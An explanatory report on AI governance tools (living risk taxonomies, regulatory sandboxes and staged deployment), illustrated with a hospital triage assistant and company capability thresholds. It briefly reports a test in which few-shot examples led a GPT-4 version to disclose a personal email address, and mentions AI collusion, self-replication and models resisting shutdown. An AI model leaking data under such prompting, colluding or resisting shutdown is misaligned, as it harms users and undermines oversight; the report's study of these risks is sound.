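# Living risk taxonomies, controlled testing environments and staged deployment in AI governance

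## What are these three tools, and what is each meant to find?

Governments and AI companies have three main tools for finding the risks of an AI system before everyone has it. A living risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the ways AI can cause harm, which its maintainers revise on a schedule or when new evidence arrives. Controlled testing means trying the system where someone can limit the damage, either with a small number of real people under a regulator's supervision or on a computer cut off from outside networks. Staged deployment means releasing the system to a few users and checking what happened before letting in more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists all three in its survey of how developers and governments manage AI risk, and notes that evidence on how well such practices work in the real world is still limited.

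People use a risk taxonomy to work out what could go wrong with an AI system, and a controlled test to learn whether it does go wrong while someone is watching. Staged deployment shows whether it goes wrong when ordinary users have access to it and may use it in ways the testers didn't plan for.

### Hazard, risk and incident

To help keep the terms apart, suppose a hospital installs a triage assistant in its emergency department. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet when they arrive. The assistant, which runs on a general-purpose language model, writes a summary and proposes an urgency level from one to five. A nurse then decides who sees a doctor first.

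The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. One example is the assistant giving a low urgency level to a patient who is having a heart attack. Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same hazard can carry different risks in different places. The OECD explainer *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. Similarly, a wrongly low urgency level is a greater risk in a hospital where low-urgency patients wait six hours than in one where they wait twenty minutes.

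An incident is a harm that has happened. The OECD counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system caused them directly or indirectly. If the nurse notices the mistake and sends the patient straight to a doctor, the OECD would call it a hazard, not an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also requires actual consequences. Bengio and colleagues are less consistent, since their glossary extends incident reporting to failures that were only potentially harmful, while their table of governance practices limits it to cases where harm occurred. The definition determines whether the hospital reports its near misses, which provide most of what anyone can learn before a patient gets hurt.

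### Collingridge's dilemma

All three tools run into a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces this to how technologies develop. A young technology is still changing, but its effects only show once people have built products from it, spread them widely and arranged their work around them, all of which make it harder to alter.

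In the first month of using the triage assistant, the hospital could drop it in an afternoon, but would have almost no reason to after seeing it handle only a few hundred patients. Three years later, the staff know a great deal about how the assistant fails, but it is much harder to remove. The hospital has cut its triage nurses by half and rebuilt its records software around the assistant's summaries, and some of the remaining nurses have never sorted a waiting room without it.

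Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave people exposed in the meantime. Rapid technical change makes the problem worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals (2026)* pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the built-in tendency of legal institutions to fall behind technical change. The two are separate, because Collingridge's dilemma would hold even if a technology developed slowly, since the knowledge would still arrive after the commitments. Faster development only shortens the time between them.

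*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his proposals for dealing with it. These included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake, limiting how entrenched a technology becomes, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. He also thought that experience with similar technologies could help people avoid large mistakes with a new one, even before they knew much about it.

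The three tools can all be read as responses to Collingridge's dilemma. A taxonomy carries over knowledge from earlier systems, and a controlled test produces new knowledge while few people, or none, are exposed. Staged deployment mostly addresses the other side of the dilemma, by keeping the decision to release correctable for longer. Collingridge's preference for many small units over a few large ones fits AI badly, though. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. A hospital that stages its own release carefully may still rely on a model that thousands of other organisations adopted the same week.

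### Where the tools come from

Risk taxonomies come from safety engineering. Engineers in fields such as chemicals and aviation have long started a safety analysis by listing hazards, then working out what could cause each one and what could prevent it. Some of their methods are now used directly in AI work. Bengio and colleagues mention fishbone diagrams, which trace an accident back to its causes, and the bowtie method, which maps the controls that come before and after a harmful event. AI lists such as the MIT AI Risk Repository are so broad partly because the technology they cover has no single plant or aircraft to inspect.

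The regulatory sandbox began in British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, proposed it in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) as a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The FCA opened it to applicants in June 2016. One of the proposed safeguards followed the model of clinical trials: firms could test only on customers who had given informed consent.

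The FCA's main aim for the scheme was to promote competition, and the early results in its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) are largely commercial. The regulator accepted 50 of the 146 applicants in the first two rounds, and 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. The trials also revealed problems. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies faced swings in the currencies' value and uncertain transfer times, and around a third of the firms that tested in the first round changed their business model significantly before launch. Still, AI regulators have inherited a tool designed to get products to market safely, and finding unknown dangers was only part of its purpose.

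Staged deployment comes from two earlier practices, the older of which is the drug trial. In 1937 an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was poisonous, and the product killed more than 100 people. Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug, and in 1962 added a requirement for evidence that the drug works. Drug developers now usually test in phases, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The other practice comes from software companies, which send a new version to a small share of users, watch for errors, and then widen the release.

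The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* defines staged deployment of AI as a gradual release in which the developer must validate safety before expanding who has access or what the system can do. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 is the usual first example.

### Two things called a sandbox

Lawyers and engineers use the word "sandbox" for different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. In regulation, a sandbox is a programme of supervised trials. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a comparison of such programmes by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, an authority typically selects applicants, usually in small groups, supervises their trials for between three months and two years, often relaxes some rules or penalties, and reports on what it learned. The EU AI Act obliges member states to provide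 such a programme for AI. Engineers use "sandboxing" to mean restricting what a program can reach, for instance by removing its internet access, so that nothing it does during a test can affect the outside world.

The two kinds of sandbox have overlapped from the start. Alongside its supervised trials on real customers, the FCA proposed a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would test on data without entering the market. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted, and describes hybrids that combine a regulator's oversight with a computing facility. From here on, "regulatory sandbox" means the legal programme and "isolated test environment" means the sealed-off computer system. "Real-world testing" means a trial on real people or in real conditions before a system goes on sale or into service, inside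 or outside a regulatory sandbox.

Testers can try things in an isolated test environment that would be reckless anywhere else, because nobody outside can get hurt. But the environment has no patients, queue or tired night-shift nurse, so testers can't find problems that depend on them.

### The triage assistant under all three

Before installing the assistant, the hospital's safety team goes through a risk taxonomy line by line. This takes little effort and brings up dangers the team might not have thought of. For example, the assistant could rank patients who write in poor English lower, or reveal one patient's details to another. Nurses could stop checking its proposals, and patients might learn which words move them up the queue.

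The team cannot tell from the list how likely any of these hazards is in their own hospital. The list will also lack hazards that arise from local details, such as a records system that cuts off every summary after 300 characters and so drops the last symptom. Coverage also varies between lists. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, to complement other assessments, and left out bias and privacy, which the previous year's edition had covered. A team that relied on the newer edition alone could miss two of the hazards above.

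Next, the supplier runs the assistant in an isolated test environment on 5,000 past cases whose outcomes the hospital knows. Suppose this shows that the assistant underrates heart attacks when the main complaints are nausea and tiredness. The supplier has then learned something valuable without harming any patient. The weakness is that clinicians wrote the old case notes in tidy prose, which is not how frightened people write. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong scores on standard tests still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testing in only one language can also miss failures. The OECD reports that in a testing pilot in Singapore, a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin.

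The hospital then enters a regulatory sandbox and tries the assistant on 500 consenting patients, with a nurse reviewing every proposal before anyone acts on it. (The FCA suggested much the same for automated financial advice in 2015, with human advisers checking each recommendation before the customer's money moved.) The team now sees how people actually type, where they get confused, and the truncated summaries. But the trial leaves out many of the most urgent cases, because patients who are unconscious or in severe pain cannot consent. It also gives little evidence of whether the nurse, who was assigned to check the assistant during the trial, will still check it a year later on a crowded night.

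A trial is also likely to miss rare failures. If a failure affects a proportion *p* of patients, independently of one another, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a dangerous error affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 500 patients has about a 5% chance of showing it. The hospital would need about 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%.

Only staged deployment is likely to supply numbers like that. The hospitals introduce the assistant in one emergency department, then five, then the region, widening access only if the rate of dangerous underrating stays below a limit they set beforehand. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends setting such limits before deployment and having the means to roll the system back. But the error will have happened to about three of those 30,000 patients. Staged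 deployment finds a rare harm by letting it happen to a few people instead of many, and only if somebody notices. If the assistant ranks a patient low and the patient gives up waiting, goes home and dies there, the death may never appear in the hospital's figures. A few months at each stage also won't reveal that nurses are slowly losing their triage skills.

The assistant may change between stages. A drug normally remains the same compound throughout its trials, but a supplier can replace the model underneath the triage assistant overnight, and the evidence from the first 30,000 patients then applies to a system the hospital no longer runs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's examples of good staging include treating each model update as a new deployment. If updates arrive every month and a stage takes three months, the assistant would keep restarting and never move beyond its first emergency department.

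## How is a living risk taxonomy built and kept up to date?

A hospital team looking for a list of AI risks can choose from dozens, and the MIT AI Risk Repository is an attempt to put them in one place. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, maintain it with colleagues at the University of Queensland. They collected lists that others had published, copied out the risks, and sorted them under common headings. By December 2025 the repository had 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

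Existing lists of AI risks use the same words for different dangers. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model leaks personal details from its training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. A supplier and a regulator could both tick off "privacy" after checking different things.

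### Finding the lists

On 4 April 2024 the team searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers for English documents that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had missed. These steps produced 17,288 records.

Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and moves likely matches to the top of the list. Among other conditions, they could stop only after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they screened 7,945 in total. This saves a great deal of work but depends on good ranking. As a check, the team required four papers they already knew were relevant to turn up, but only three did. Because of what the team calls a bug, the software had ranked the fourth several thousand records further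 down. When they switched to another ranking model, the missing paper appeared almost immediately.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search supplied 21 of these, citations 13, and experts nine, so the search alone would have found slightly fewer than half. This matters for the later versions because the team has not repeated the search, and every framework added since has come from a recommendation.

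The team also left out frameworks that cover only one sector, place or category of risk. For the hospital, this means specialised medical lists are missing. Slattery and colleagues suggest that people in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics may want one of those as well.

### From a published list to a common scheme

The team records each category or subcategory in a framework as one database entry, with its source, a quotation and a page number. It keeps the original wording and tries not to guess what the writers meant. Some entries are unusable, such as one framework's heading about governance and regulation with no explanation of the risk. The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries in its scheme of harms.

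They built that scheme using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers pick the published scheme that best suits their material, sort a batch of entries into it, look at what doesn't fit, change the scheme, and repeat. For this scheme, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which has six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses.

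*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2025) gives a longer account of the changes, round by round. One author sorted 100 entries and found that many of those that did not fit the existing categories concerned technical failures and weak security. The team therefore added a seventh area for the performance and safety of the AI system itself, and also added subcategories for racing between developers and for failures of governance. After another 100 entries, the team widened the labels because they were too closely tied to language models. After the remaining 577, it split one subcategory in two, separating AI systems that pursue the wrong goals from those that merely have dangerous abilities.

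The procedure is quick and easy to trace, but the result depends on which existing taxonomy it starts from. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing taxonomy acts as a "lens". Six of their seven domains still follow the outline of one written for language models.

### Causes and harms

The team soon found that it needed two classification schemes. Some frameworks grouped risks by how they arise, for example through malice or error, while others grouped them by the harm they cause, and neither set of categories fitted within the other.

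The causal taxonomy therefore records three things about each entry:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system makes the decision that causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each has a third option, "other", for entries that are unclear or fall under both. "Intentional" includes harms that are expected but not wanted, so an employer who automates a department expecting layoffs causes an intentional harm, even if the employer regrets it.

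This scheme was also adapted from an existing one, a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The coders found the term "cause" too vague to apply and replaced it with "actor". "Actor" then became "entity" after an outside expert objected that people use guns to kill people, but guns are not actors.

The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last column of the table below gives the share of frameworks in the April 2025 version that mention each domain.

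| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain | Frameworks that mention the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 71% |
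| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness | 75% |

A domain can be widely covered even when one of its subdomains is neglected. The discrimination and toxicity domain appears in 70% of the frameworks, but only 17% include unequal performance across groups, the subdomain that matters most for patients who write in poor English.

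### Coding two risks by hand

One hazard in the triage example is "The assistant ranks patients who write in poor English lower." The entity is AI, because the sentence attributes the decision to the assistant. The intent is unintentional, because nobody expected this result when pursuing a goal, and the timing is post-deployment. The harm belongs under unequal performance across groups, which covers systems whose accuracy depends on who the user is. Unfair discrimination is closely related, but the coder has to choose the single most relevant subdomain.

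If the source had instead been worded "The supplier trained the assistant only on notes by fluent speakers," the entity would be classified as human and the timing as pre-deployment, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

For unfair discrimination, the coders marked AI as the cause in 70% of entries and humans in 15%. Slattery and colleagues concede that some of the original writers meant to hold developers responsible, even though their sentences had "the model" as the subject. The causal figures therefore reflect how people write about AI risk and are weak evidence about where the risks come from.

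The other hazard, "Patients learn which words move them up the queue," is easy to classify by cause (human, intentional, post-deployment) but harder to classify by domain. The repository's main page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes using an AI system to gain a personal advantage over others by cheating in the subdomain for fraud, which fits. The subdomain for security vulnerabilities also fits, because it includes manipulating a system so that it produces unsafe outputs, and everyone else in the queue now waits behind someone who is less ill. A coder would choose fraud if they focused on what the patient wants, or security if they focused on what happens to the assistant.

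(Anyone who writes down the result should use the subdomain's name. Fraud is number 4.2 on the website and 4.3 in the published paper.)

### Four versions in sixteen months

| Version | Frameworks | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | more than 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

Anyone can propose a framework through a public form or by email. When the team includes a framework, it also writes to the authors to ask what else it should read. The core team decides what to include and keeps a public record of what it accepts and rejects. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) reports that from the second version onwards, a single author has done the copying and coding and referred unclear cases to the group.

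Between May 2024 and March 2025, people proposed 44 documents and the team accepted 22. Over the rest of 2025, they proposed 78 and the team accepted nine. Slattery and colleagues don't explain the drop in acceptances. Most of the broad frameworks may already be included, which would fit with the December 2025 update creating no new subdomain. Or the drop could reflect who makes the suggestions. People who wrote existing frameworks will tend to recommend work they know, and without a fresh search there is no way to tell what they all miss.

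Updates have come more slowly than planned. At the end of 2024, the team intended to publish one every quarter of 2025, but it published only two that year. The 2026 paper describes two reviews a year. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its pages still listed December 2025 as the latest update, and no later version has been found.

A figure from the repository is only useful with the version attached, because even the project's own pages lag behind the database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* still gives the April 2025 figures of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks. Announcements also report changes imprecisely. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) says the fourth version added about 200 entries, but the totals differ by 113.

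The team says the work depends on continued institutional support and promises to label the site a static archive if updates stop.

### How much a single list leaves out

The strongest reason to pool risk frameworks is that most of them cover so little. In the April 2025 version, the average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covered 19. (The paper's summary gives the highest coverage as 70% and credits a different framework, which covers 16. The correct figure is 79%.) By December 2025 the fullest framework covered 20, and the average was still 8. A hospital that picked one framework at random would, on average, miss two thirds of the subdomains.

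The average makes existing lists look somewhat more carelessly made than they are. Some are narrow on purpose, such as one on harm to nonhuman animals. The count also treats a subdomain as covered whether a framework gives it a chapter or a sentence, and a framework that covers two subdomains thoroughly may be more useful to a specialist than one that mentions 15 in passing. But general frameworks have gaps too. The Generative AI Profile from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a general guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and it covers 10 of the 24 subdomains. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers 15.

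### Why multi-agent risks came late

The 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, shows the main weakness of building a list out of other lists. These risks arise when AI systems interact, and they can appear even when each system is safe by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced a long study of the subject in 2025, sorts them into three kinds: miscoordination between systems that share a goal, conflict between systems with different goals, and collusion, where systems cooperate in unwanted ways. One experiment on miscoordination used driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. Although all the models aimed to clear a path, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.

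Neither 2024 version of the repository had a subdomain for these risks. The April 2025 update added one, along with the study and two other frameworks that discuss them.

It could hardly have come sooner under the repository's rules. The team creates a category when entries don't fit the existing ones, and each entry must come from a published framework. Somebody must therefore notice the danger and publish a taxonomy that includes it. Then somebody must recommend the taxonomy, and a coder must get to it.

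The last two steps are slow on their own. Of the nine frameworks the team added in December 2025, five dated from 2023 or 2024. One was a discussion paper that the British government prepared for its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Another, a 2024 research agenda on the safety of language models, already discussed failures among multiple AI agents. So people who used the repository in December 2024 missed a risk that had already been published.

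The main study was included even though it covers only multi-agent risks and the rules exclude documents about a single category of risk. The team was right to bend the rule, because applying it strictly would exclude the specialised work that tends to describe new dangers first. But a user can't know how often the team will make such exceptions.

By the end of 2025, multi-agent risks still appeared in only 7% of the frameworks, or about five of them. Slattery and colleagues note this and urge more attention to the subject in future frameworks. Their request is sensible, but it also shows how much the repository depends on what other people choose to write about.

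### Severity, duplicates and judgement

The database doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, so an entry about profanity has the same standing as one about biological weapons. The number of entries on a risk doesn't measure its likelihood or severity either, because it partly reflects how finely writers divide a subject. In the April 2025 version, exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together account for 5%. Slattery and colleagues say their catalogue isn't meant to argue that some risks matter more than others. When the first version came out, Slattery told VentureBeat (*MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*) that the next phase would show which risks worry experts most. The project has since asked 272 experts to rank the risks, but the ranking is separate from the database.

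Copying each list as it stands creates duplicates. Around 60% of the frameworks mention some version of the risk that AI will leak or infer private information, and each of these frameworks adds at least one entry. The 1,725 "risks" are therefore entries, and there are far fewer distinct risks. The paper acknowledges this overlap, and the domain taxonomy exists largely to group the overlapping entries.

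Some groups are also counted more than once in the percentages. Three of the 65 frameworks are successive papers by Weidinger's group at DeepMind, and two of those cover the same 13 subdomains. The International AI Safety Report appears twice, as the 2024 interim edition and the full 2025 report. So although 37 frameworks mention privacy, fewer than 37 groups independently chose to include it.

Each coding decision rests on one person's judgement. As a test before screening, two reviewers assessed the same 23 articles and agreed on 21. Nobody has published a similar test for assigning risks to subdomains, which matters more to users. Slattery and colleagues say that double coding would reduce errors and that outsiders should test whether they reach the same answers.

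Some of the errors are visible. In the April 2025 paper, the table of domains shows China's framework covering two of the seven, while the table of subdomains shows it covering 15 subdomains spread across all seven. In the first table, the results for China's framework and the one next to it seem to be swapped. This does little damage, and anyone can catch it because the team publishes everything, with quotations and page numbers. That openness is the team's best answer to doubts about its judgement, but it doesn't help the hospital much unless somebody there has time to check.

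### Lists with other sources

A government's list changes when the issuing body publishes a new edition. The repository contains the 2024 editions of NIST's profile and China's framework, which comes from a national cybersecurity standards committee. Outsiders can't add to either document by filling in a form, but readers know exactly who is responsible for the text, and it stays the same while a company works to comply with it.

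Vulnerability databases, by contrast, add entries in response to faults in particular products. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) added 277 reports in a 2026 release.

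## How does an entry in a risk taxonomy become a test or a rule?

Before an entry such as "leaks personal information" can guide a decision, someone has to rank the risk against others, choose what to measure, set the level that counts as unacceptable, run a test, and say what happens if the system fails.

For the triage assistant, the hospital might start with underrated heart attacks. It measures how often the assistant puts a confirmed heart attack in either of the two least urgent levels, and sets the limit at 1%. If 200 of the hospital's 5,000 past cases were heart attacks, the assistant can underrate at most two and still pass. If it fails, the supplier must fix it before any patient uses it.

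This rule can still give the wrong result. An assistant that underrates 2% of heart attacks, twice the limit, would pass about 24% of the time by luck. If the hospital instead allowed no errors, an assistant that underrates 0.5%, half the limit, would fail 63% of the time.

### Ranking the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

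For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

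Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. No risk fell below 5%.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers, partly because the definition of catastrophe covers outcomes of very different sizes. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths equals a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold. The researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. An expert who gave environmental harm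 a high figure may have been thinking of an expensive outcome rather than a deadly one, and the published percentages don't separate the two.

The percentages can't be combined either. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a joint estimate. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon.

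The estimates may also reflect who was on the panel. Its members were specialists in AI risk, many of whom may have joined because they were worried, and each rated the areas they worked on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters did. They also report that their figures agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, a loose standard that would count 10% and 1% as agreeing. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse events (800 million deaths in one case), so the comparison doesn't show which group is right.

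The order of the top risks is not clearly more reliable than the percentages. On the five-point severity scale, the top three risks all score 3.49, and the fifth scores 3.44. The study separates broad groups of risks better than it ranks individual ones.

The results for particular sectors are probably more useful to the hospital. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when experts named the risks that most concerned them. The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to it. A hospital that worked down the severity ranking would address 19 other risks before its nurses' habit of not checking. The study also didn't assess which risks are cheap to reduce, which a safety team with a limited budget would want to know.

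### From a named risk to a grade

Most taxonomies stop at naming the risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing company Eticas, has 70 active subcategories. It shows in full how one of them, the leaking of personal information, becomes a test or a rule.

The entry first separates the risk from the ways it can happen, each of which needs its own test. A model can reveal something a user typed in earlier (disclosure), something from its training data (memorisation), or one customer's data to another customer.

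To test disclosure, the auditor puts a personal email address into the model's context and measures the share of attempts in which the model later reveals it. The test has three versions. In the easiest for the model, the auditor adds nothing to the request. In the others, the auditor first shows the model either one or three examples of a model giving such information away.

| Examples shown first | Attempts that revealed the address | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
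|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The model was a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Its overall grade is the worst of its three results, an E, which is the lowest available. The grade is also labelled "systemic" because two of the three tests reached a severity of at least 3. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that an average would hide the useful finding. The average is 45%, which does not show that the model refused the attacker who made the least effort every time, then began to comply after a single example.

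The severity scale depends on how the leak happens. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% for disclosure but 30% for memorisation. The reasoning is that a user who types in an address has some idea of the exposure, while a person whose details were in the training data has none. Someone has to make this moral judgement before percentages can be converted into grades.

Because the grade is the worst result, adding a harder test can only leave it the same or make it worse. Two grades are therefore comparable only if both auditors tried equally hard. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish the thresholds for this example but keep most of the others private. They call the thresholds a first attempt, and they took the results from a published benchmark rather than an audit of a system in use.

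They also have no test yet for leaks between customers, which may be the most important leaks if the triage supplier serves 40 hospitals. The entry at least shows this gap as an empty slot, so a buyer can ask about it.

An E doesn't oblige anyone to act, however. For that, a company or a government has to attach a consequence.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

The largest AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability fixed in advance. When a model reaches one, its developer must add safeguards. Because the thresholds apply before anyone has been hurt, they are based on what the model could do.

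OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each risk it tracks. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards while still in development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

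Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, each marks a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and each comes with a recommended level of security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

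| Company | Version in force | Risks covered by thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |

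*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's safety rules was on the way, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it yet. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's shows how hard it can be to write one. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

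"Double" here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

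Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't be.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that the company based this view on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the threshold partly concerns how fast a company's research is moving, which no test of a single model can show. But outsiders may therefore disagree about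 when the threshold was met. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The required response has changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace.

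For automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of how its models behave, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors. So crossing the threshold now leads to more work and disclosure, but in most circumstances no longer commits Anthropic to stopping.

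### Categories that companies add and drop

OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among the risks it tracked. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) found safety experts divided over the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others worried about what had changed. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium" risk.

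Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

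Anthropic has made similar changes. In October 2024 it replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help with a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, the company tests it further and speeds up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but those safeguards don't take effect automatically. Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it first chose, called for stronger safeguards. The same update added the threshold for AI research.

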